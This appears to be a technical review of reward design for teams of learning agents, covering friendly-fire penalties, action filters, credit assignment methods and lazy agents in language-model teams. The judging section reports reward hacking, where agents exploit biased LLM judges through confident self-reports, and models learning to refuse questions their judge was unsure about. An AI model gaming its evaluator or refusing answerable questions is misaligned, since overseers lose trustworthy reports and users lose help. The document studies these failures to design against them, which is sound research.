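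The researchers concluded from the rise in draws that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. That is true by their measure, which counts a win the same whether one aircraft survives or two. A designer who also cares about losses has to compare the aircraft saved with the wins given up. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra penalty saved 40 aircraft in 1,000 episodes and turned 30 wins into draws. It would be worthwhile if an aircraft were worth more than three quarters of the difference between a win and a draw. The researchers' conclusion might hold for cheap drones, but probably not for aircraft with pilots on board. The comparison should also include the aircraft that caution saved from enemy fire.

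The experiment can't show how much friendly fire a team should accept in general. Every scheme included the 2-point penalty on the shooter, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding a penalty on the victim. The researchers did not try a larger penalty on the shooter, the agent that decides whether to fire. The paper also doesn't describe repeated training runs, and slight differences between two trained policies can arise by chance.

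The third scheme, which added half of the partner's reward to each agent's own, did worst. Under the base reward, both types of aircraft averaged about 1 point. Sharing would have raised both averages to 1.5 even if they had fought exactly as before, so the increase for the more agile type does not prove that it fought better. The other type fell below its original average. If the reported rewards include the shared half, the reward it earned itself must have dropped by at least a third. This fits the researchers' suspicion that some agents had become lazy. They tested only one fraction and, unlike OpenAI, did not change it as their agents improved.

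### Penalties alongside other rewards

Selmonaj and colleagues also trained a separate policy for escaping. Its reward consisted only of penalties for being shot down, shooting a friend or leaving the map. They compared it with a version that added 0.1 points for each step an aircraft spent more than 13 km from an opponent and deducted 0.1 for each step within 6 km. Twenty steps beyond 13 km earned enough to offset the penalty for a friendly kill, and an episode could last 300 steps.

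Aircraft trained with the distance reward survived for slightly less time. A third version required high speed as well as distance and led to more defeats because fast aircraft flew off the map more often. The researchers thought this happened because an aircraft could collect enough points to keep a positive total even after a penalty.

However, a positive total makes harm worthwhile only if the dangerous act earns more points than the alternatives, because points that a reward-maximising agent would receive either way do not affect its choice. Flying fast earned more points, and it also carried aircraft over the boundary. When designers add a steady reward for speed or distance, they should therefore check whether an agent can earn more of it by endangering a teammate, and include that amount in g.

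*Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (2025) penalizes defenders for getting too close to teammates, but the penalty is small relative to the other rewards. Each defender earns 10 points for intercepting its assigned attacker and loses 0.03 at each step for every teammate within a minimum safety distance. The reward for one interception therefore offsets the penalty for about 333 steps near one teammate. The defender also earns 10 points for each unit of distance it gains on the attacker, so gaining 0.003 units offsets the penalty for one such step. A penalty this small can steer a defender towards the safer of two nearly equal routes, but it cannot stop the defender from cutting past a teammate to make an interception.

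### When nobody knows whose bomb went off

Penalizing the agent that did the harm requires a record of who did it, which the 2018 Pommerman team competition did not provide. Agents saw only part of the board and could kick each other's bombs, so they often could not tell who had laid a bomb. Flames from one bomb also set off others, so the owners of both bombs might share responsibility for a death.

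The environment did not provide a record of who laid and who kicked each bomb, even for training. Gao and colleagues, who built the Skynet team, suggested changing the program to provide one, so that training could use it while the agents still played without it.

In the meantime, they based their penalty on the outcome. An agent lost 0.5 points when its teammate died and gained 0.5 when an enemy died, regardless of who laid the bomb, so there was no need to trace it. An agent whose bomb kills its teammate loses the full 0.5 every time, as if p were 1. But it loses the same amount when an enemy kills the teammate and the agent could not have helped. These undeserved losses make it harder to learn which actions were at fault. Difference rewards try to solve this problem by estimating each agent's effect on the outcome.

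The values also determine how many enemy kills offset a teammate's death. A bomb that kills one enemy and one teammate gives a net reward of zero, the same as the best one-for-one trade in the air combat study. A bomb that kills both enemies and a teammate gives 0.5, plus the reward for winning.

An agent that died on the winning side received a reward of 0.5 at the end of the game. A smaller reward for dead winners gives agents a reason to survive, but a dead agent still benefits from the win, so training can still reinforce the suicidal play that Gao and colleagues warned about. The smaller reward also doesn't discourage idleness, since hiding in a corner helps an agent survive. The researchers acknowledged that their rewards still did not separate one agent's contribution from the other's.

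### Removing dangerous actions

In addition to rewards, Skynet used a program called the ActionFilter, which removed certain actions from an agent's choices before each move. It barred an agent from laying a bomb when the distance to its teammate, measured in horizontal and vertical steps, was less than the sum of their two blast strengths. Three other rules stopped agents from walking into flames, entering positions with no escape, or laying a bomb within range of an existing one.

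This kind of filter works regardless of how much the agent would gain from the forbidden act, so the designer doesn't have to estimate g or p. It also prevents the harm during training, whereas a penalty is applied only after the harm has happened. The escape rules apply to any bomb the agent can see, so they protect it from its partner's bombs as well as the enemy's.

The rule about teammates was crude, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged. At the start of a game, each agent has a blast strength of 2, so the rule applies when the teammate is up to three steps away. In the open, that range covers 24 cells. Flames spread only along rows and columns, so they can reach at most eight of those cells. Once each agent has picked up one item that strengthens its bombs, the rule covers 60 cells around an agent at the centre of the board, about half the board.

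The rule also misses some dangers. A teammate outside the zone can still walk into the blast during the ten steps before the bomb explodes. None of the four rules forbids kicking a bomb towards a teammate, and the version Skynet used treated moving bombs as stationary. The researchers thought a filter that looked ahead to check whether an agent could escape might work better. The competition allowed 100 milliseconds per move and choosing one took about 3 on average, so there was time to run such a filter.

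Gao and colleagues proposed removing the filter once an agent had learned the basics, so that it would no longer restrict the agent's strategy. However, the agent may never have learned the rule. If the filter always blocks a bomb beside a teammate, the agent never sees what that bomb would do and has no experience from which to learn to avoid it. Their paper reports no test of what happened after the filter was removed.

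A safer approach is to lift the restriction during training but keep the penalty, so that the agent can learn from the consequences. *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (Peng, Pang and colleagues, 2018) describes a team called Navocado that lifted one restriction this way and finished first among the learning agents in the competition. Its designers barred the agents from kicking bombs while the two partners first trained together, then allowed kicks and continued training. The agents began to attack more, and games shortened from about 500 steps to 400. Peng and colleagues did not report how often partners killed each other before and after the change. A designer who removes a safety rule should measure how often partners kill each other, and keep the filter in the finished system if the harm returns.

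### Training where teammates cannot be hit

*Battle* and the StarCraft games switch off damage between teammates. This is the most complete of these remedies inside a simulator, but it is the least useful in a system where the damage is real, because a network trained this way may shoot straight through a teammate.

Training agents alone has a similar effect. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) moved the air combat project to a three-dimensional simulator and trained each pilot network in duels. The pilots observed only themselves and the nearest enemy, because the researchers thought information about other aircraft might make precise flying harder to learn. The reward contained no penalty for a friendly kill, but it deducted 0.1 points for every shot, which discourages careless firing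 in general.

These pilots then fought in teams under a commander network that assigned each one to attack, manoeuvre for position or defend. In battles of ten against ten, the best version won 83% of the time. The paper does not specify whether a shot in this simulator can destroy a teammate. If it can, the pilots have no way to avoid hitting teammates, because they don't receive teammates' positions. The commander observes the nearest friendly aircraft but does not control individual shots.

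The group is connecting its agents to VR-Forces, a widely used military simulation. Anyone who moves such agents into a setting with friendly fire would have to retrain them with teammates in view or add a filter that blocks the cannon whenever a friend is inside the cone of fire. The filter would be easy to build in simulation, since the cone is 3.5 km long and 8 degrees wide and the simulator tracks every aircraft's position. On a real aircraft, the filter's performance would depend on how reliably the sensors could locate friends.

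### Agents that become too cautious

A penalty large enough to prevent harm can also prevent useful action. In Pommerman, bombs are the only way to clear walls and kill enemies, but an agent that lays them badly kills itself. Peng and colleagues noted that agents can settle on never laying a bomb. To avoid this, they changed the set of actions so that their agent either laid a bomb or chose a destination on the board, and a standard route-finding program worked out the steps to get there.

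The same problem appears in *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for teams of learning agents. The paper reports that deducting a point for a loss often makes agents avoid combat altogether. To discourage this, the simulator counts a timed-out battle as a loss for the learning team if both sides have the same average health.

*Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (Huynh, Cao and Wu, 2024) penalised inaction more directly. Its agents lost 1 point for a tie and 1 for dying, and gained 1 for each dead enemy. Early in training, they also earned 0.005 points for laying a bomb. The finished agents beat Skynet in 96% of games and Navocado in 88%.

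That reward contains no penalty for a teammate's death, and the paper does not report how often partners killed each other. The wins do not show that a penalty is unnecessary, because the new agents also trained differently, against a changing population of opponents. The tie penalty may make friendly fire more attractive. When one enemy remains and time is running out, killing it earns 1 point and avoids the loss of another, so g is 2 instead of 1. If the program could trace only a quarter of friendly kills, this increase in g would raise the penalty needed to deter a bomb that also kills the partner from 4 to 8. A designer who adds a penalty for inaction should therefore recalculate the penalty for harm.

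Huynh and colleagues also introduced their penalties gradually. They multiplied the game's own rewards and penalties by tanh(1.2x), where x is the average number of enemies an agent kills per game. The multiplier is 0 for an agent that kills nobody, 0.83 at one kill per game and 0.98 at two. Agents could therefore experiment with bombs early in training without being punished for blowing themselves up, and the penalty for dying grew as they improved. The same schedule could apply to a penalty for harming teammates, as long as nobody uses the agents before the penalty reaches full strength.

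Mild penalties for colliding with teammates can work worse than severe ones. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several drones carrying nets chased an evading drone. The researchers found that mild penalties for collisions between pursuers slowed the learning of effective ways to spread out, so they ended the episode after any such collision and applied a large penalty. When a pursuer's body hit the target, they instead applied a mild, continuous penalty and let the episode go on, so that the pursuers could gradually learn to avoid these collisions while still trying to catch the target.

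Ending the episode adds to the penalty because the agent loses any reward it would have earned later. A drone about to make a catch therefore loses more than one with little chance of reward. But an agent that expects further losses can benefit from an early end. The pursuers lose points for being far from the target, so a drone that has fallen behind could gain by ending the episode. The explicit penalty has to be larger than the losses that drone would avoid.

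The drone designers also removed a possible gain from harm by giving neither side a reward when its opponent crashed or left the arena. This encouraged pursuit and evasion over forcing a crash. A team designer can do the same by giving no reward for a kill if the shot also hits a teammate. This reduces g, so a smaller penalty is enough.

Where the gain is hard to estimate, constrained reinforcement learning offers a way to set the penalty during training. The designer chooses a limit, such as one friendly kill per 100 episodes, and the program adjusts the penalty after each batch:

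new penalty = max(0, old penalty + η × (observed rate − limit))

Here η is a small positive number that controls how fast the penalty changes. If agents kill three friends per 100 episodes, the penalty rises, and if they kill none, it falls. This can reduce over-caution because the penalty stops growing once the team meets the limit. The designer still has to decide how many friendly kills are acceptable, and the program can only respond to harm it records.

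### Harm that the penalty does not cover

A penalty for shooting a teammate gives an agent no reason to help one. Selmonaj and colleagues noticed that some aircraft fled even when using the fighting policy, particularly when their side greatly outnumbered the enemy. An aircraft that flees obeys the rule against friendly fire but leaves its partners to fight without it. These aircraft were probably not free-riding, because they lost 5 points for leaving the map and so were not improving their own scores. The researchers blamed a lack of training in uneven fights, and more of that training would be a better remedy than another penalty.

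An agent that never fires can also be responsible for friendly fire. In the same study, a commander network chose which aircraft should attack and which enemy each should target. Its reward left out the friendly-kill penalty, so it lost the same 1 point for a downed aircraft whether an enemy or a teammate had fired the shot. It could send two aircraft after the same enemy from opposite sides and put each in the other's line of fire. The pilots had finished learning by then, so they could not adapt to dangerous orders. A penalty should apply to every agent whose choices can cause the harm, including one that only gives instructions.

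## Crediting each agent for its own effect on the team

A team reward removes an agent's motive to harm a teammate, but when the team wins, training reinforces whatever each member did, including shooting a partner or, as in the Pommerman match that Gao and colleagues described, sitting idle. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's actions contributed to the joint result, so that training can reinforce those that helped.

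### One choice under three rewards

Suppose an aircraft and its partner meet a group of enemies. If the aircraft holds fire, its partner destroys six of them. If it fires through its partner, it destroys ten and the partner destroys none. If it waits for a clear shot, it destroys seven on average and the partner still destroys six.

| Action | Individual reward | Team reward | Difference reward |
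|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Fire through the partner | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Wait for a clear shot | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The difference reward is the team's result minus the result it would have had if this agent had taken a default action. The default here is holding fire, so the last column is the team's result minus 6. An individual reward makes friendly fire the best choice, while the team reward and the difference reward both make waiting better by 3 points. An agent's actions always rank in the same order under these two rewards, because the number subtracted does not depend on the agent's action. But an aircraft that holds fire gets 6 points for its partner's work under the team reward and nothing under the difference reward.

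Friendly fire still earns 4 points in the last column, because it is better than doing nothing. An agent that has not yet discovered waiting will therefore learn to shoot. With waiting as the default, the three rewards would be −7, −3 and 0, which keeps their order but makes friendly fire count as a loss.

The difference reward is easier to learn from than the team reward when many other agents affect the result. Suppose 80 more aircraft are fighting elsewhere, and the number each destroys varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 5. Their total then has a standard deviation of about 45, much larger than the 3-point gap between waiting and shooting. Under a team reward, the agent would have to try each action about 1,800 times before the gap was twice its standard error, compared with about 90 times if it had only four such teammates. The difference reward subtracts the other aircraft's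 results, which are the same whichever action the agent takes, and leaves only the random variation in the agent's own encounter.

Much of that variation comes from training, because learning agents sometimes try random actions. If each agent has a chance ε of acting randomly, the chance that at least one of n agents is doing so is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, according to *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. When ε is 5%, that chance is 23% for a team of five and 98% for a team of 81.

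### How researchers estimated credit in games

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described difference rewards in 2001. The training program records the team's result, replaces one agent's action with a default action, leaves the other agents' actions unchanged, and calculates the new result. It then subtracts the new result from the real one, and repeats this for each agent. This is simple when a formula gives the result. In a long game, the program has to reset the simulator and play on, and in the physical world it usually cannot go back. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason researchers came to predict the alternative outcome instead of producing it.

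COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, makes such a prediction with a critic, a neural network that estimates the team's future reward for any combination of actions. An agent's credit is the estimate for the action it took minus the average estimate for all the actions it could have taken. The average weights each action by how often the agent currently chooses it and holds the teammates' actions fixed:

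credit = Q(action taken) − Σ π(b) Q(b)

Here Q is the critic's estimate and π(b) is the probability that the agent chooses action b. Say the aircraft holds fire half the time, shoots through its partner 30% of the time and waits 20% of the time. If the critic is accurate, the average estimate is 8.6. Waiting then gets a credit of 4.4, friendly fire 1.4 and holding fire −2.6. Training reinforces friendly fire at first, because its estimate is above the agent's current average. Once the agent waits often enough to raise the average above 10, friendly fire gets negative credit.

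Value decomposition splits the team's value into a part for each agent. In VDN (value decomposition networks), each agent estimates how good each of its actions is, and training adjusts these estimates until their sum predicts the team's reward. Peter Sunehag and colleagues developed VDN partly to deal with what they called the lazy agent problem. When one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's early attempts get in its way and lower the team's reward, so training teaches the second agent to do nothing. QMIX, from Tabish Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a more flexible formula in which a higher estimate for one agent never lowers the team's total. This lets each agent pick its own best action without consulting the others.

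These methods can handle the earlier example in which two aircraft either wait or shoot through each other. The team destroyed six enemies if both waited, five if one shot and two if both did. The closest sums that VDN can produce are 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5, which are slightly wrong but still favour waiting. They fail when the best action depends on what a teammate does, as in the Climb Game, a standard test in which both agents receive the reward shown:

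| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent picks B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent picks C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, C has the best average reward for each of them, so both move to C. From there they can improve to both choosing B, which earns 7. They stop there because if one agent switches to A alone, the reward falls from 7 to −30. A difference reward would not help, since A is a bad choice while the partner picks B. *Negative Update Intervals* avoids this by leaving episodes with failed coordination out of the agents' training memory. Its agents consistently found the best joint policy in the paper's firefighting game, which has the same pattern of rewards. The drawback for friendly fire is that the discarded episodes may be the ones in which teammates hurt each other.

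COMA, VDN and QMIX are now mainly of historical interest for teams of language models. COMA has to consider every action an agent could take, but nobody can list every message a model might write. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, add that QMIX's condition is hard to justify for messages, because the same message can help in one context and hurt in another. Current methods either give every message in a run the same score or estimate credit by removing or replacing messages.

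### Careless teammates and conflicting individual rewards

Credit assignment cannot correct for harm that the team's reward doesn't reflect. In Fanti's survival game, agents had to stay inside a shrinking safe zone, and a team kept earning reward as long as either of its two members was alive. In three of the four team versions, rewards rose for about 4 million steps and then fell. By 10 million steps, one member of each team often died early by standing outside the zone, while its partner lived much longer. Fanti suggested that the shared reward let sloppy play by teammates persist in training, but did not test this. The agents might also have learned to keep away from everyone because opponents were dangerous.

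A difference reward would not have solved the problem. If the partner outlives the careless agent either way, the team's result is the same, so the careless agent gets zero whether it lives or dies. The designer has to change how the team's result is measured, for example by counting the steps that each member survives.

Individual rewards can still help agents learn when team rewards are rare. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces IRAT, a method that gives each agent two policies. The individual policy learns from the agent's own rewards and plays the training games. The team policy learns from the team reward in those same games, and the finished agent uses it. Early in training, a penalty for differing keeps the team policy close to the individual policy, so it picks up basic skills. Later, a growing penalty pulls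 the individual policy towards the team policy.

In tests of IRAT on five-a-side football, the team earned 1 point for a goal and players earned individual rewards for good passes, shots and positions. Agents trained with IRAT scored an average of six goals per evaluation game within 5 million steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million. Agents that learned only from goals reached about the same final level, but only near the end of the 50 million steps. Agents that learned only from individual rewards improved quickly, then got worse after about 15 million steps as they found ways to collect those rewards without scoring. Agents trained on the sum of the two kinds of reward also ended below those trained with IRAT.

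In another test, three agents had to reach a small target at the same moment. Their individual rewards discouraged collisions, but the target was smaller than the agents, so they could not all reach it without colliding. IRAT earned far more team reward than the alternatives, and its agents collided more than those trained on individual rewards alone. That was the right outcome in this game, but if collisions had damaged teammates, IRAT would have taught the agents to disregard the only reward that discouraged the damage. Designers who use IRAT should therefore put any penalty for harming teammates into the team reward.

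### Lazy agents in language-model teams

Many current methods for training language models use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. In the simplest version for teams, every message in an attempt receives the same credit.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies such a system, called ReMA. One agent plans the solution to a maths problem and monitors progress, while a second carries out the steps. Both run on the same network with different instructions. After training, the second agent often returned a blank message or repeated what the planner had written. The pair's score on MATH500, a standard test of 500 problems, was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses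 raised it to 75.6%.

The researchers measured laziness by blocking the network's access to one message and checking how much its predictions for the next message changed. During ReMA training, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the cause to the training formula, which divides the credit for an attempt by its number of turns. If two attempts succeed, one in two turns and one in six, each turn of the shorter attempt gets three times the weight. Attempts with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so training reinforced them more. Zhang and colleagues write that shorter attempts are also favoured when both fail, but dividing by fewer turns should make the penalty for each turn larger. The bias would then favour laziness mainly on problems that one agent can solve alone. This laziness differs from ordinary free-riding because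 the idle agent gained nothing by avoiding work and received the same reward as its partner.

The paper's remedy, Dr. MAMR, stops dividing by the number of turns and adds credit for messages that influence the next one. It also lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards the agent when doing so makes a correct final answer more likely. The table gives average scores over seven maths tests.

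| Training method | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Two agents did worse than one until the researchers dealt with the laziness. Removing any one of the three changes lowered the smaller model's score on AMC23, a set of competition problems. The score fell from 62.5% to 55.0% with the division by turns restored, to 52.5% without credit for influence, and to 57.5% without restarts.

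Influence alone would be a poor reward for a team whose agents might sabotage each other, because a misleading message can change a teammate's next step as much as a helpful one. Dr. MAMR also rewards the final answer, which limits this risk.

### Removing an agent or replacing its message

Li and colleagues credit an agent by checking how the team does without it. In their two-agent team, a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Solver also answers each question alone, and the Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's solo score. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0 for help the Solver did not need, and −1 for misleading the Solver. This is a difference reward with silence as the default action. Removing the Solver would leave the team without an answer, so the Solver's reward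 combines the two scores.

Compared with a shared reward, this method raised scores on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for the four models trained with GRPO. Other results were mixed. On AMC23, one model's score rose from 20% to 35% and another's fell from 57.5% to 45%. That test has only 40 problems and the researchers trained each model once, so even large changes may be due to chance. The method also required more computation than the shared reward.

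Chen and colleagues' method, C3, assigns credit by replacing an agent's message instead of removing the agent. It returns the team to the moment before the message, has the agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one. The credit for an alternative is its average result minus the average for the others. Removing the agent gives its teammates an input they would never normally see, so it measures the value of having the agent there rather than the value of what it wrote.

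The researchers tested how well C3 ranked alternative messages in a two-agent team. They compared its rankings, based on four continuations of each message, with rankings based on 16 new continuations. The correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two sets of rankings that each used 16 continuations. For a critic trained on the same data as C3, the correlation was 0.29, and it remained below C3's even with up to four times as much data.

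They then trained two-agent teams with C3 and two alternatives, using five training runs for each. With a tight limit on answer length, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500. MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit, reached 74.5%, and MAPPO, which uses a critic, reached 69.3%. With a limit four times as long, C3 improved on the untrained model by 2.3 percentage points across four tests, compared with 1.2 for MAPPO. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, because it regenerates only the messages after the one it is testing.

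The method becomes less useful as a chain of agents grows. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for the first agent's messages into two halves and checked whether both ranked the messages in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. In the longest chain, what the first agent wrote made almost no difference to the final result, so there was little credit to measure. A longer chain also leaves fewer continuations for each message when the total is fixed. Eight continuations spread over five messages leave fewer than two alternatives for each, too few for a comparison.

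C3 also depends on restoring everything that affects what happens next. If one agent deletes a teammate's files, returning to an earlier point in the conversation does not bring them back. Unless the files are restored too, the new run will start with them already missing and understate the harm the deletion caused.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a training method for teams in which a planner assigns tasks to workers. Each agent's reward includes the team's success, the change in that success when the agent is missing, and whether its calls to outside tools were valid. A team trained this way scored an average of 32.6 on four research and question-answering tests, against 30.8 for a similar team that shared only the final reward. The proportion of workers that harmed the result fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, a modest improvement given that the method penalises such harm directly.

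Its formula sets the planner's individual credit to the average of the workers' credits, counting every negative credit as zero. This may matter for friendly fire, because a worker that damages the result lowers the planner's reward no more than a useless worker does, except through the shared reward for success.

### Sharing credit for the same work

Removing one agent at a time can undervalue work that two agents both did. If each finds the same error in a document, the team loses nothing when either is removed, so neither gets credit. The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging what each agent adds over every possible order in which the agents could join the team, so two agents that find the same error each get half the credit for it.

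*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three agents looking for contradictions in a set of documents. Each distinct true finding adds 0.25 to the team's score, and each false one subtracts 0.0625. The difference reward in the table uses the same scoring, with an empty report as the default.

| Agent's report | Own score | Team reward | Difference reward | Shapley value |
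|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: two true findings | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Agent 2: one of the same findings, one false | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Agent 3: three false findings | −0.19 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

The team reward gives Agent 3 as much as Agent 1, although Agent 3 made nothing but mistakes. Agent 2's difference reward is negative because the team would score higher without its report, but its Shapley value is positive because it shares the credit for a finding that Agent 1 had already made.

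He and colleagues trained teams of four small language models on this kind of task and tested them on new documents. They scored each team by F1, which combines the proportion of contradictions the team finds with the proportion of its reports that are correct.

| Training reward | F1 | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.5% | 33.3% |
| Own success | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| Team reward | 10.9% | 15.3% |
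| Shapley value | 15.9% | 58.4% |

Agents trained on their own success more than doubled their F1 when they worked alone, but as a team they did worse than untrained agents because their false reports accumulated. Rewarding agents by their Shapley values penalized each agent for its own false reports. The benefit was much smaller in teams of eight, where F1 rose from 19.5% to 20.1%.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley values for language-model teams on the grounds that agents gain almost nothing by copying a teammate and cannot increase their share through sabotage. The example contradicts both claims. Agent 2 earned half the credit for a finding it could have copied. If it also stopped Agent 1 from reporting anything, it would be the only agent with that finding. The reward would encourage this defection, because Agent 2's Shapley value would rise from 0.06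 to 0.19 while the team's score fell from 0.25 to zero.

The agents that He and colleagues trained had little opportunity for this, because they could not edit or delete each other's messages. When agents can do so, the program has to compare the team's actual score with the score it would have had without the sabotage. If Agent 2 had left its teammate alone and reported nothing, the team would have scored 0.31, and Agent 2 receives a difference reward of −0.31 for the sabotage. If the program removes only Agent 2's report and leaves the sabotage in place, Agent 2 receives 0.19.

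### When a judge estimates the credit

All of these calculations need a reliable score for the team's result. Maths problems have known answers and software can have tests, but many tasks have neither. For those tasks, designers often ask another language model to judge the result or each agent's part in it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true quality plus bias plus random noise. Averaging more judgements reduces the noise but leaves the bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Training reinforces whatever the judge overrates. In the aircraft example, waiting scores 3 points higher than friendly fire. If a confident report from the shooter raised the judge's score by 4, friendly fire would score higher than waiting.

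Subtracting one judged result from another removes a bias that affects both equally, but not a bias caused by the agent's own message, such as the shooter's report. According to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the most damaging mistake in judging agents is to accept an agent's account of its work and pass a failure as a success. Checking the outcome itself, such as whether the partner's aircraft is still flying, avoids this mistake.

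According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges also have trouble recognising a correct answer when they could not have answered the question themselves and have no reference answer. The paper found that a model trained on such judgements learns to refuse the questions its judge was unsure about, and that using a panel of judges does not prevent this.

Li and colleagues tested a cautious way to use judgement, in which the Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other. An external check first gives both agents 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. The ratings then move each agent's reward by less than 0.2, so a correct answer always brings a higher reward than a wrong one. The higher-rated agent gets more of the credit for a correct answer and more of the blame for a wrong one.

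This discourages boasting on hard questions only. If an agent gives its ratings before it knows the result, it can expect more reward from claiming a larger part whenever the team is more likely than not to be right. It can also raise its share by underrating its partner. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings can be noisy or open to exploitation. Their results were mixed. In a team of two different models, the ratings raised the AMC23 score to 82.5%, from 72.5% with a shared reward, but lowered the score on another maths test from 27.9% to 25.4%.

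## When each agent must keep its own reward

Sharing reward is the simplest way to stop agents from profiting at a teammate's expense, but some teams cannot use it. For example, robots from several companies may work in one warehouse, each earning money for its own owner. The warehouse operator wants the best joint result, so the robots are a team, but the operator cannot make the owners pool their earnings.

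### When independent learners attack each other

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied pairs of agents that each learned only from their own reward. In their Gathering game, agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick, and a picked apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent for a set number of steps. Hits earn no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself for a while.

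After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples grew back slowly and a removed rival stayed away for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful or the rival soon returned. These differences mostly appeared early in training, and when the rate of firing changed later, it almost always rose.

Scarcity can make it worthwhile for an agent to fire on a teammate. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every four steps, and a new apple appears every ten steps. Two agents that share the supply equally get 0.05 apples per step each. If one removes the other for 25 steps, it gains an extra 1.25 apples and loses only 0.25 by spending five steps aiming. If a new apple appeared every two steps, both agents could already pick at full speed, so firing would only waste time.

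Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more often, because the benefit of removing a rival comes after the shot. When apples were very abundant, even these agents did not learn to fire.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. Defection means hunting alone. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or when the partner could share in it from further away.

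Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that the larger networks were better at learning whichever behaviour was harder. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while paying little attention to its rival, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, a wolf can catch prey alone fairly easily, but hunting with a partner requires coordination.

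Leibo and colleagues call such games sequential social dilemmas. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, but an agent can gain by exploiting a cooperator or by protecting itself from a defector. Agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect over many steps. To check that their games fit this description, they matched trained cooperators and defectors against each other and recorded what each earned. Both games had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma under some settings. A table of payoffs cannot predict how more capable agents will behave, because it leaves out how hard each behaviour is to learn.

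The agents in Gathering were not declared a team, and nobody wanted them to do well together, so their attacks were not friendly fire. But they learned only from their rewards, so calling them a team would have changed nothing unless it also changed those rewards. Teammates that keep their own rewards have the same incentive to attack if they compete for something scarce, such as a charging point, and a disabled teammate stays out of the way long enough to make the attack worthwhile. A warehouse operator who can't change the robots' rewards can still install more chargers, return disabled robots to work quickly, or offer a bonus for joint jobs.

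The results for network size also matter for testing, since weak agents may leave each other alone only because they cannot aim. The standard networks in these experiments had two hidden layers of 32 units each, tiny by current standards.

A designer who cannot remove a reward for rivalry may still benefit from reducing it. Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?* describes an experiment in which two agents learned to play the video game Pong. The researchers varied the reward for getting the ball past the other player from −1 to +1, and the agents' behaviour changed smoothly from cooperation to competition. At −1, both players were penalised for a lost ball, and they first learned never to serve. When the researchers forced them to serve, they learned to keep the ball in play indefinitely.

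### Concern for teammates' rewards

An owner can leave earnings where they are and add a term to its own agent's training reward that depends on how the teammates are doing. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain human behaviour:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

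Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, uᵢ is the adjusted reward it learns from, and the sums run over its n − 1 teammates. α sets the penalty for earning less than a teammate, which the researchers compare to envy, and β sets the penalty for earning more, which they compare to guilt. In a long game, agents earn rewards at different moments, so the researchers compared running totals in which each reward counts less over time.

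They tested groups of five agents in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, when all five had the guilt term, two consistently cleaned the river and the group earned far more than ordinary learners did. Envy did not help there. In Commons Harvest, one envious agent among the five was enough to stop the others from stripping the apple patches. It fined them with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. The apples survived, but the group lost a large part of its reward to these fines.

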